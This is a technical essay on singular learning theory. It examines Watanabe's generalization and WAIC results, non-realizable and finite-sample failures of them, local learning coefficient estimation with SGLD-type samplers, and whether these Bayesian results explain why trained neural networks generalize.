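Between these cases, the error depends on s√n, where s is the root mean square output of the true unit. For a unit with N = 10 and s = 0.1, which explains about 1% of the output variance, numerical evaluation of Watanabe and Amari's formulas gives the following averages.

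| Observations n | s√n | Generalization error × n | Training error × n | Gap × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, if s = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −2.44 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.84 | −2.38 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.93 | −2.59 | 5.52 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.71 | −4.61 | 9.32 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 4.97 | −4.96 | 9.93 |
| regular theory | – | 5 | −5 | 10 |

With 1,000 observations, the classical correction is 80% too large, even though the truth is a regular point. It comes within 1% of the actual gap only at about 70,000 observations. For a unit with a tenth of the output, this takes about 7 million. If a network's units vary in size, more data will move some of them out of the range where the correction is inaccurate, while smaller ones remain in it.

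The average functional variance V follows the last column, rising from about 3 near the singularity to 10 far from it, so WAIC stays accurate on average across this range.

A truth near a singularity does not always lower the error. A smooth prior on a and b gives the products w a density proportional to 1/|w|^(N−1) near zero, and this pulls the posterior toward the zero function. The pull reduces noise but also introduces a bias. For large s√n, Watanabe and Amari find a generalization error of

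[N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(s²n)]/2n

With four or more inputs, the error is below the regular value for every truth. With two inputs, it is above the regular value once s√n exceeds 2.8, and with three inputs, it is above when s√n is between 3.8 and 6.8. This resembles the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks an estimated vector toward zero and so lowers the expected squared error for every truth if the vector has at least three components.

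When the truth is near a singularity, choosing a model by its free energy can also lead to worse predictions. Consider a choice between the zero function and the one-unit model. If s√n stays fixed as n grows, the probability that the free energy favours the zero function tends to 1, however large s√n is. But the zero function has an error of s²/2. At s²n = 10 and N = 10, this is 5/n, compared with 2.93/n for the one-unit model.

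### Limits that are too far away

The same reasoning can count against singular learning theory, because a dataset can also be too small for the singular limit to apply. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that Watanabe's asymptotic results need a singularity that is exact at infinite data, and that with finite data the errors in these results could be huge in high dimensions, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

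In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob works out an example that should favour the theory. A tanh network with one input, 128 hidden units and no biases has 256 weights, and the true function is zero. Vaintrob splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials of increasing degree. Their coefficients shrink exponentially, so with n observations only the first few polynomials noticeably affect the loss, and the number that do grows like log n. The effective learning coefficient at a realistic n therefore reflects how many polynomials matter at that n. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment it grew roughly like the square of log n. Vaintrob puts the learning coefficient's limit at 64 and concludes that seeing it would take an astronomical amount of data.

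The figure of 64 is too high, since λ is at most 5.7 by Kurumadani's bound. The higher figure comes from setting all the outgoing weights to zero, but making the incoming weights small as well gives a far larger volume of low-error networks. The conclusion about sample size still holds. In the region that gives Kurumadani's bound, networks with an error of ε have incoming weights of about ε^(1/46). This is still 0.74 at an error of one in a million, and it falls to 0.1 only at an error of 10⁻⁴⁶.

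In the post, Vaintrob accepts that the volume of low-loss parameters governs Bayesian generalization. He does not want to return to quadratic basins; in this example every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin. The disagreement is about whether one can infer much about the size of that volume at the actual n from its exponent in the limit. One can in the one-unit model above when s√n is small, but apparently not in the 128-unit network.

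### Truths outside the model

So far, the model has contained the truth. If it does not, let w₀ be the parameter with the lowest expected loss, and measure errors relative to w₀. Two matrices that coincide in the realizable case now come apart:

I = the average outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) at w₀

J = the average matrix of second derivatives of −log p(x|w) at w₀

If w₀ is unique and J is positive definite, the classical derivation needs only one change. The estimate ŵ has covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n around w₀, and the expected loss has curvature J. The expected generalization error is therefore half the trace of J · J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, which is tr(IJ⁻¹)/2n. The training error is again its mirror image, so

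expected gap ≈ tr(IJ⁻¹)/n

The Takeuchi criterion adds an estimate of this quantity to the training loss. When I = J, the trace is d and the criterion reduces to AIC.

Watanabe proves that the equations of states also hold in this case, with λ = d/2 and ν = ½tr(IJ⁻¹). (A sentence in Watanabe's later paper on cross-validation omits the ½, but the surrounding formulas are consistent only if it is included.) The Bayes generalization error is still d/2n, but the functional variance V tends to tr(IJ⁻¹), so WAIC makes the right correction without estimates of I or J. V and the estimated Takeuchi correction each differ from this limit by order 1/√n, but from each other only by order 1/n. Isolated copies of the best parameter are harmless here, as they are in the realizable case.

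For example, the model with 18 measurements and 200 observations assumes a noise variance of 1. If the actual variance is 2, J is the identity matrix and I is twice the identity matrix.

| Method | Expected training error | Expected generalization error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Bayes prediction | −0.135 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

AIC and DIC each add only 0.09, half of what is needed, so DIC estimates the Bayes error as −0.045. Bayes prediction does better than maximum likelihood here because the model's distributions are too narrow and averaging over the posterior widens the predictive distribution. If the actual variance were ½, maximum likelihood would have the lower error, 0.0225 compared with 0.045 for Bayes prediction. So the two methods can differ at leading order even in a regular model, if the model is wrong.

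### When the best parameters are singular as well

Suppose now that the truth is outside the model and that the best parameter isn't unique or J isn't positive definite. The Takeuchi criterion is then undefined, since J has no inverse. Watanabe's theory still applies under two conditions. All the best parameters must give the same distribution p₀, and near them the log density ratio f = log p₀(x)/p(x|w) must satisfy

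E[f] ≥ c E[f²]

for some constant c > 0. The left side is the excess loss, which pushes the posterior toward the best parameters. E[f²] measures how much the training data can fluctuate in favour of a worse parameter. The condition ensures that wherever the fluctuations are large, the excess loss is large too.

If the model contains the truth, Watanabe's other assumptions guarantee this condition, and for small f the excess loss is about half of E[f²]. The condition also holds if J is positive definite, because E[f] is then quadratic in the distance from w₀ and E[f²] is at most quadratic. It can fail only when the truth is both singular and outside the model. Watanabe's *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) calls the condition renormalizability, proves that the usual laws hold under it, and studies a case where it fails and the learning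 curves behave differently.

A model with a single parameter is enough to see how this happens. Let each observation be a point in the plane with standard normal noise in both coordinates, and let the model restrict the mean to the parabola (w, w²). If the true mean is (0, ½), the excess loss is

½w² + ½(w² − ½)² − ⅛ = ½w⁴

so w₀ = 0 is the unique best parameter, but the curvature J is zero there. The model is regular by the earlier definition, with a Fisher information of 1 + 4w², and only the position of the truth makes the problem singular. The distribution changes at first order in w, so E[f²] is about w². The ratio of E[f] to E[f²] is then about ½w², and no positive constant c will do.

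With weak curvature and full-strength noise, the estimate strays far from zero. The training loss contains a noise term −wZ/√n, where Z is standard normal, and balancing it against ½w⁴ gives

ŵ ≈ (Z/2)^(1/3) n^(−1/6)

The excess loss ½ŵ⁴ is then of order n^(−2/3), not 1/n. For maximum likelihood, the expected generalization error is about 0.16n^(−2/3), the training error is −0.49n^(−2/3), and the gap between them is 0.66n^(−2/3). With a million observations, this gap is 66 times larger than 1/n. The training error is also three times as large in magnitude as the generalization error, so the two are no longer equal and opposite.

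With a smooth prior, the error of Bayes prediction is about −0.16n^(−2/3). It is negative because averaging over the posterior can produce distributions outside the model that are closer to the truth than any inside it. The learning coefficient λ is ¼ here, but λ/n does not predict the actual error. V/n still matches the gap on average because the noise is normal and the integration by parts from the previous section is still valid, but this match isn't guaranteed in general.

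The true mean would be exactly (0, ½) only by coincidence, but a mean close to that point also departs from the usual behaviour at ordinary sample sizes. At (0, 0.49), J is 0.02 and the Takeuchi gap is 50/n. That formula is accurate only when n is well above 250,000. With 1,000 observations it gives 0.05, while the actual gap is about 0.006.

When the true distribution is outside the model and singular for it, Watanabe's cross-validation paper describes λ and ν as unknown constants. Someone who fits a large network to photographs may well be in this situation and has no practical way to check the condition on f.

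### Few data in a regular model

The classical relation can also fail without any singularity. Consider linear regression with d standard normal inputs, standard normal noise and n observations. The parameter is identifiable and the Fisher information is the identity matrix, so the model is as regular as possible. For d below n − 1, the errors of maximum likelihood have exact averages:

training error = −d/2n

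generalization error = d/(2(n − d − 1))

When d is small compared with n, both are about d/2n in size. When d is close to n, the generalization error grows very large. The next table is for n = 200. Its last two columns are averages for Bayes prediction with a flat prior, and the WAIC column gives WAIC minus the training loss of the true distribution.

| Parameters d | Classical gap d/n | Actual gap, maximum likelihood | Bayes generalization error | WAIC |
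|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.347 | 0.244 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 5.19 | 1.151 | 0.342 |

With 180 parameters, WAIC is too low by a factor of more than three. Its derivation does not assume regularity, but it still drops terms that are small only when n is large. Leave-one-out cross-validation drops no such terms and, computed exactly, averages 1.174 here, which is the expected error with 199 observations.

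With more parameters than observations, infinitely many values of w fit the training data perfectly, and maximum likelihood no longer picks one. Additional observations remove this ambiguity because it comes from the data set, whereas the nonidentifiability of a singular model comes from the model itself. With 180 parameters and 18,000 observations, the gap is 0.01005, close to the classical value d/n of 0.01. At a true singularity, more data does not bring the gap to d/n. The one-unit network with a true function of zero has a gap of 2.94/n however large n is, and the classical correction is more than three times too large.

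Modern networks often have both problems at once. Watanabe's theorems apply in the limit as n grows with the model fixed, and they don't specify how large n has to be. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, they don't establish that the Bayes error is close to λ/n, even if λ were known to be 500.

A sample size n that is large compared with λ is sometimes enough for a model to reach its limiting behaviour, but not always. The regression function (w₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀)x has a thousand parameters, but only their sum affects the function, so it is equivalent to a one-parameter model and 50 observations are plenty. Vaintrob's network has a λ of at most 5.7, yet no data set is large enough to show its limiting behaviour.

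### A bound for high-dimensional models

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, try to connect λ with generalization at finite n and without Bayesian learning. They work with λ(w), the local learning coefficient at a parameter w, and first prove that at any local minimum of the expected loss, if the loss is analytic,

rank of the matrix of second derivatives ≤ 2λ(w)

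The proof uses coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a nonnegative remainder in the other directions. The squares alone would give a coefficient of r/2. Adding the remainder cannot enlarge the region of low loss, so λ(w) is at least r/2.

Their second theorem bounds the number of small balls needed to cover all the loss functions near a global minimum w₀. From this they derive a bound on the gap. For every w within a distance δ of w₀, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/2B²),

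expected loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η

B is the largest possible loss in the neighbourhood, and L and C describe how quickly the loss changes with the parameters. The bound does not explicitly include the number of parameters, so it can be finite for a network with more weights than examples, though L and C may well grow with the network's size.

The bound assumes that the model contains the best possible predictor, that the loss is analytic, and that the covariance of the loss gradient is at most a constant times the matrix of second derivatives. It applies to a trained network only if the weights are within δ of a global minimum of the expected loss. The term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. ReLU networks are not analytic. In Muta and Imaizumi's experiments, the inequality for the rank held roughly for networks with the smooth GELU activation but had no clear support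 for ReLU networks.

The constants are also large. With L = B = 1 and λ(w₀) = 10, the square-root term is 4.3 at 10,000 observations, although the loss can't exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only after about 184,000 observations. It shrinks as 1/√n, whereas the gap in Watanabe's theory shrinks as 1/n.

It is also unclear whether λ explains anything here that the rank does not. In their proof, Muta and Imaizumi first derive the covering bound with the rank in the exponent, then replace the rank with 2λ, which is never smaller. One of their examples is a reduced rank regression with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and a true matrix of rank 1. Two weight settings that both give the true matrix have local coefficients of 7 and 10.5, so their bounds differ. But the two settings compute the same function, so they have the same training loss and the same expected loss on every data set.

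## What can be measured at a single trained network

Watanabe's theorems are about averages over a posterior, but training a neural network produces a single vector of weights, w*. Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is impractical, so researchers sample only a neighbourhood of w* and use the samples to compute either the local learning coefficient or the functional variance. The local learning coefficient measures how complex the solution is for that model, but only the functional variance estimates the gap between training and generalization error. Both require hundreds or thousands of extra gradient steps. The second derivatives of the loss at w* are not an adequate substitute in a singular model, because they miss the higher-order behaviour of the loss in directions where its curvature is zero.

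### Why second derivatives are not enough

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in perpendicular directions. A zero eigenvalue means the loss has no quadratic term in the corresponding direction, but it doesn't determine whether the loss rises through higher-order terms, or how fast. The table compares four error functions of two parameters, a and b, which both range from −1 to 1. The middle columns give the share of this square in which the error is at most ε.

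| Error | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Share, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share, ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 and 2 | 0.0000785 | 0.00000000785 | 1 |
| a²b² | 0 and 0 | 0.056 | 0.0010 | ½ |
| a⁴ | 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | ¼ |
| 0 (completely flat) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three functions all have a zero Hessian at the origin. Yet when the tolerance ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the volume of good parameters falls by a factor of 55 for a²b² and 10 for a⁴, and stays the same for the flat function. Muta and Imaizumi's lower bound on λ is half the rank of the Hessian, so it is zero for all three.

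A popular measure of flatness is the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which comes from the Laplace approximation. It is minus infinity for all three of these functions. Leaving out the zero eigenvalues works if the loss is completely flat in those directions. But in a real network many eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, so the result depends on the cutoff below which eigenvalues are left out.

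The Hessian can also differ between weight settings that compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it lowers the curvatures along the incoming weights by a factor of 100 and raises those along the outgoing weights by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues used this in 2017 to argue that sharp minima can generalize as well as flat ones.

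### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the volume law to the neighbourhood of one parameter. Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L, and take a ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower expected loss. V(ε) is the volume of the parameters in this ball whose expected loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. For small ε,

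V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ(w*) (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

and the exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient. If λ(w*) is 20 and m is 1, halving the tolerance makes the volume 2²⁰ times smaller, or about a million times. It therefore takes 20 more bits to specify weights that are twice as accurate.

Rescaling a ReLU unit does not change the exponent λ(w*). Rescaling is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, and any such change multiplies small volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, which can change c but not the exponent.

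The definition uses the expected loss, which nobody can compute, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ(w*) from the training loss Lₙ. They use the property behind WBIC: if the likelihood has the power 1/log n, the average excess of the total training loss over that of the best parameter is about λ log n. Dividing by log n gives the estimator

λ̂(w*) = (n/log n) × [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

The average is over parameters w drawn from a distribution proportional to

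exp(−nLₙ(w)/log n − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

whose second term keeps the samples near w*. With 50,000 training examples, n/log n is 4,621. An average excess loss of 0.01 per example therefore gives an estimate of 46.

Older flatness measures also perturb the weights and record how much the loss rises, but they usually add Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. Here the loss determines where the samples go, so they can spread far along a valley and only a little across it.

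The same formula gives the error tolerance the estimator uses. If λ(w*) is 1,000 and there are 50,000 examples, the samples have an average excess loss of 0.22, which is large for a network whose training loss is almost zero. The estimate then describes how the volume grows at errors of about 0.2, whereas the volume law describes its growth at errors close to zero. In Vaintrob's tanh network, the growth rates at these two scales were very different.

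### Sampling near the trained weights

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w + (τ/2)[γ(w* − w) − (n/log n)∇L_B(w)] + √τ z

where L_B is the loss on a small random batch of training examples, z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and τ is the step size. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights back toward w*, the second moves them downhill, and the noise pushes them around. The analyst records the batch loss at every step, discards the early part of the run and averages the rest.

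Three settings affect the answer: the strength of the pull γ, the step size τ and the number of steps. We can see how by looking at a single direction in which the loss rises by ½cv² at a distance v from w*. If the sampler runs long enough with small steps, v becomes normal with variance 1/(nc/log n + γ), and the direction adds

½ × (nc/log n)/(nc/log n + γ)

to λ̂. This is nearly ½ if nc/log n is much larger than γ, and nearly zero if it is much smaller. With 50,000 examples and a curvature c of 0.01, the direction adds 0.49 when γ is 1 but only 0.16 when γ is 100. A strong pull therefore hides exactly the flat directions that the estimator is supposed to measure.

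With a weak pull, the sampler may instead wander into another minimum. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region large enough to cover the minimum but too small to include its neighbours. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ from 1 to 10 when a run has problems. They only conjecture that the pull gives the true λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. Some condition is necessary because, if γ stayed fixed while n grew, the distribution would eventually favour the global minima with the smallest λ, however far they were from w*.

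The choice of step size τ involves a similar compromise. In the same direction, with P = nc/log n + γ, a finite step multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − τP/4), so large steps make the estimate too high, and the sampler diverges once τP reaches 4. With small steps, the variance takes about 1/(τP) steps to approach its final value, and the estimate is too low until then. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the run must be long enough for the variance in the flattest direction to converge with steps that small.

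Lau and colleagues choose the SGLD step size using a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a slower sampler that rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. They calculate how often that algorithm would have accepted the SGLD steps and aim for 90 to 95%. Their guide recommends larger steps if the rate is too low, but smaller steps are needed to raise it. They also advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

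Estimates can even be negative when w* is not a minimum and the sampler finds weights with a lower loss, which is common if training stopped early. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, avoid this problem in one experiment by replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs. This makes w* a global minimum, but the estimate then applies to a different data distribution.

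### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, are the best test cases for the SGLD estimator because Aoyagi derived their learning coefficients exactly in 2024. Until then, according to Furman and Lau, the evidence that the estimator found the true value came only from toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau tested it on 545 random linear networks, as did Lau and colleagues in a later revision of their paper.

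| Approximate parameters | Widths | Networks | Training examples | SGLD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 99 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 50–500 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 99 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 93 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 54 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The estimates closely followed the theoretical values over this range, both at randomly generated true weights and at weights found by gradient descent. However, the data had no noise, and the researchers tuned the sampler for each size range. Aoyagi's formula gives only the smallest coefficient among all the true parameters, so the correct value at randomly generated weights could have been higher.

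For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could only check consistency. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed with the Metropolis-adjusted sampler for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. When they rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, the estimates stayed the same, as they should. However, they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which requires knowing the factor.

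Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a stricter test, with an exact coefficient for the weights where the sampler starts. They used two kinds of true parameters in deep linear networks. The first kind has the smallest possible coefficient, and these networks had up to about 100 million parameters. The second kind is more typical, but computing its coefficients requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited the networks to about 10,000 parameters.

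They compared five samplers. Each had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at that step size. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less scatter, and were better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. This fits the calculation above, since no single step size suits both very steep and very flat directions.

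SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most singular ones. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at typical minima. So if a network moves from one kind of region to the other during training, part of the measured change can come from the sampler.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. They also estimated the coefficients of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent results there, whereas SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible. The true coefficients are unknown, however, so this test shows that RMSProp-SGLD is stable but not whether it is accurate.

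No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. Far enough from the minimum, a gradient step overshoots it and lands even farther away on the other side. In practice the samplers can still stay near w* long enough to give good estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call it an open problem to explain why.

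The estimator can also fail on a regular model. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used 500 observations to fit polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 and got estimates below half the number of coefficients, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. The model stays regular on such an interval because two polynomials that agree there have the same coefficients, although Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes it singular.

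The pull toward w* is a more likely cause. Lakkapragada set γ to 1, and with 500 observations n/log n is about 80. For inputs spread evenly between −½ and ½, the average of (x³)² is 0.0022. If the loss is half the squared error, the coefficient of x³, taken alone, adds only 15% of the ½ it should add to the estimate, and the coefficients of higher powers add even less. For inputs between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x³ would add 92%. Polynomials of degree 500 or more also have more coefficients than there are observations.

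### What the coefficient predicts

Most early applications compared estimates between networks without knowing the true values. In 2023, Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, although the training loss was close to zero in most runs.

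These estimates came from runs of 2,500 or 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷. With 50,000 training images, the quadratic calculation implies that after 3,000 such steps, a direction with curvature 0.36 reaches 63% of its final variance, while one with curvature 0.01 reaches less than 3%. The estimates therefore mostly reflect the steep directions, and a lower value could result from smaller curvatures rather than a smaller λ(w*).

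The coefficient does predict how a Bayesian posterior divides its weight between solutions. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the expansion of the free energy, which gives the log odds between two minima as approximately n times the difference in training loss plus log n times the difference in λ. If two solutions have coefficients of 20 and 25 and there are 10,000 examples, the second needs a training loss about 0.0046 lower per example to be as probable as the first. As Wang and Murfet say, it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent has the same preference.

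Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, present the coefficient as a measure of effective local complexity. This complexity is relative to the model. Lau and colleagues illustrate the point with

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is the identity function, f₂ is a random lookup table, and w lies between 0 and 1. The coefficient is ½ at w = 1, which gives the identity, and 1/16 at w = 0, which gives the lookup table. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution, because many values of w come close to it.

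The coefficient also does not determine how well the network itself generalizes, because two weight settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients, as in Muta and Imaizumi's reduced rank regression. Even for Bayesian prediction, the gap between training and generalization error depends on ν, not λ.

A related approach estimates the volume instead of its exponent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures how far the weights can move before the network's predictions change by a chosen amount. This method needs only a few samples and also works far from a minimum. But rescaling the weights changes the volume at a fixed tolerance, and the volume does not estimate the gap between training and generalization error either.

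### Estimating the gap from local fluctuations

With plenty of data, the simplest way to estimate generalization loss is to hold some examples back. When data are scarce, an alternative is WAIC's correction V/n, where V is the functional variance. V is estimated with samples from a distribution that uses the full likelihood, whereas the local learning coefficient is estimated with samples from one that raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n.

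*A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) computes V from samples around the trained weights. The samples come from noisy gradient descent on the whole training set. A penalty on large weights, with strength α, takes the place of a prior.

They also prove a result for linear regression with more parameters than observations. The gap in question is that of a single draw from the posterior, with new outputs at the same inputs. In units where the noise variance is 1,

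n × gap = Σ cⱼ/(cⱼ + α)

where the cⱼ are the curvatures of the training loss. Ten directions with a curvature of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 give 10/1.1 = 9.09, however many other parameters have no effect on the training loss. The theorem says that the difference between the expected V and this sum vanishes at a rate of roughly 1/√n, regardless of the number of parameters. It requires normally distributed inputs whose total variance stays bounded as the number of parameters grows.

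Okuno and Yano tested the method on simulated regressions with 1.5 times as many parameters as observations. They compared it with Thomas and colleagues' 2020 adaptation of the Takeuchi criterion to singular Hessians.

| Singular values of the input matrix, divided by √n | Observations | n × gap | Langevin V | Takeuchi estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first ten, then 0 | 400 | 9.09 | 8.95 | 9.54 |
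| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 800 | 4.46 | 4.34 | 788 |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, … | 800 | 43.5 | 39.4 | 721 |

The Takeuchi estimate roughly counts the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. That works in the first row, where every eigenvalue is either large or exactly zero, but fails badly in the other two. Ignoring eigenvalues below 0.1 lowers the estimate in the second row to 278, which is still more than 60 times too high. The theorem does not cover the third row, because the total variance grows without limit there. V is 9% too low in that row.

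The posterior in Okuno and Yano's linear regression is exactly normal, so their theorem covers models with many parameters but no crossings or cone points. Watanabe's theorems allow crossings and cone points but not that many parameters, and neither result covers a large neural network.

For networks, the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Okuno and Yano trained tanh networks with one hidden layer on simulated data and measured the generalization gap of the trained network itself, again using new outputs at the training inputs.

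| Observations | Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | n × gap | Langevin V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 350 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 15 | 150 | 2,550 | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 15 | 150 | 2,550 | 31.2 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 600 | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 150 | 2,550 | 31.9 | 32.8 |

In the last row, the classical correction of 2,550/n is 80 times too large, while V is within 3% of the gap. With 50 observations, V is only about half of the gap, probably in part because the sampling runs were too short. All runs had 3,000 steps of the same size. In that many steps, the variance along a direction with a curvature of 0.2 reaches 26% of its final value with 50 observations and over 99% with 1,000. The networks also started near the true weights and trained for only 15 to 300 steps, so these results are weak evidence about networks trained to convergence.

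Okuno and Yano then fitted networks with 700 to 1,800 parameters to seven real data sets of 208 to 949 observations. They compared the training loss plus the correction from V with the loss from tenfold cross-validation. The two agreed closely on a data set about computer processors (0.646 and 0.637) and less well on one about the weather in Ankara (0.560 and 0.417). Across the seven data sets, they report a rank correlation of 0.75 between the corrected loss and the cross-validation loss, compared with −0.75 for the training loss alone. But seven data sets are few, and the cross-validation runs started from weights already trained on all the data, including the points held out for testing. This makes the cross-validation losses too low, and may be why the corrected losses were higher on six of the seven data sets.

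Even with a perfect sampler, V would not exactly measure the trained network's own gap, because Watanabe's relation applies to averages over the posterior or random draws from it, whereas training selects weights for their low loss. The trained network's gap and the Bayesian gap are the same in a regular model with plenty of data, but they can differ in a singular model, where V estimates the Bayesian gap. In the model w³x, the Bayesian gap was only about half of the gap for maximum likelihood.

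## Whether the Bayesian results explain why trained networks generalize

Large neural networks usually predict new data well, even though they could fit their training data in ways that predict badly. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, illustrates this with handwritten digits. A typical network can fit both the training images with their correct labels and the test images with random labels. It can therefore represent functions that are right on every training image and useless on other images, but it rarely learns one when trained only on the training images.

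Singular learning theory, the field that grew out of Watanabe's work, suggests an explanation with four premises:

1. The posterior favours regions of the parameter space where nL + λ log n is low. Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the region's learning coefficient.
2. Gradient training ends in regions that the posterior favours.
3. The number of training examples n is large enough for this expression to rank the regions correctly.
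4. Networks from regions with a low λ predict well on new data.

### Which regions the posterior favours

A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy therefore proves the first premise for large n, if the loss is analytic and his other conditions hold.

The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic. Skalse uses the loss min(|a|, |b|) to show that, without analyticity, the posterior need not concentrate near a singularity as n grows. Like a²b², this loss is zero on a cross, but the arms of its posterior have the same width everywhere. If a and b range from −1 to 1, about 10% of the posterior lies within 0.1 of the crossing for any large n. For a²b², this share rises from 18% with 10,000 observations to 69% with a trillion.

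The usual reply is that smooth activations can approximate ReLU closely. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a ReLU network with five hidden units and for a smooth version of it. When the true function needed all five units, the estimates were 0.555 and 0.556. Both estimates must be wrong, because only five of the 21 parameter directions, those that rescale units, leave the ReLU network's function unchanged, and the loss rises quadratically in the other 16. λ is therefore 8 for the ReLU network and at least 8 for the smooth one. Murfet and colleagues inferred from the discrepancy that the loss is not quadratic there, but a sampling failure is more likely.

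### Gradient descent and the posterior

Training on small random batches adds noise to gradient descent, which makes it resemble the Langevin samplers described earlier. Murfet and colleagues cite several papers suggesting that the long-run distribution of this process is the posterior, but they list the connection as an open problem. Skalse does not object to this premise and considers gradient descent quite similar to Bayesian sampling empirically.

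In the comments on Skalse's post, Vaintrob disagrees. Networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition sometimes memorize the examples instead, and Vaintrob thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing training from sampling. Skalse replies that the memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so one would have to compare how often each solution occurs with its posterior probability.

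A trained network's generalization error also depends on when training stops. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) trained networks with one input, two hidden units and one output on 100 examples. When the true function was zero, the generalization error reached a minimum partway through training and then clearly rose. When the true function needed both hidden units, the error did not rise meaningfully.

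Fukumizu explains the difference for linear networks. Directions that carry real signal stand out from the noise by a fixed amount, so gradient descent finds them quickly. The noise directions differ from one another only by an amount of order 1/√n, so gradient descent takes about √n times as long to find the strongest of them. Between these two times, the network has learned the signal but fits the noise less closely than the maximum likelihood estimate does. Stopping then lowers the generalization error because the network learns signal faster than noise, rather than because of the volume of good parameters.

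### Averaging compared with a single fit

Even if gradient training sampled perfectly from the posterior, a trained network would be a single draw, so its expected error would be the Gibbs error (λ + ν)/n, not the Bayes error λ/n. In Watanabe's test with the tanh network, the estimates of λ and ν give an error of 0.028 for the prediction averaged over the posterior and 0.068 for a single draw. The regular theory would give 0.045 and 0.09, so singularities also reduce the error of a single draw, but by a smaller proportion.

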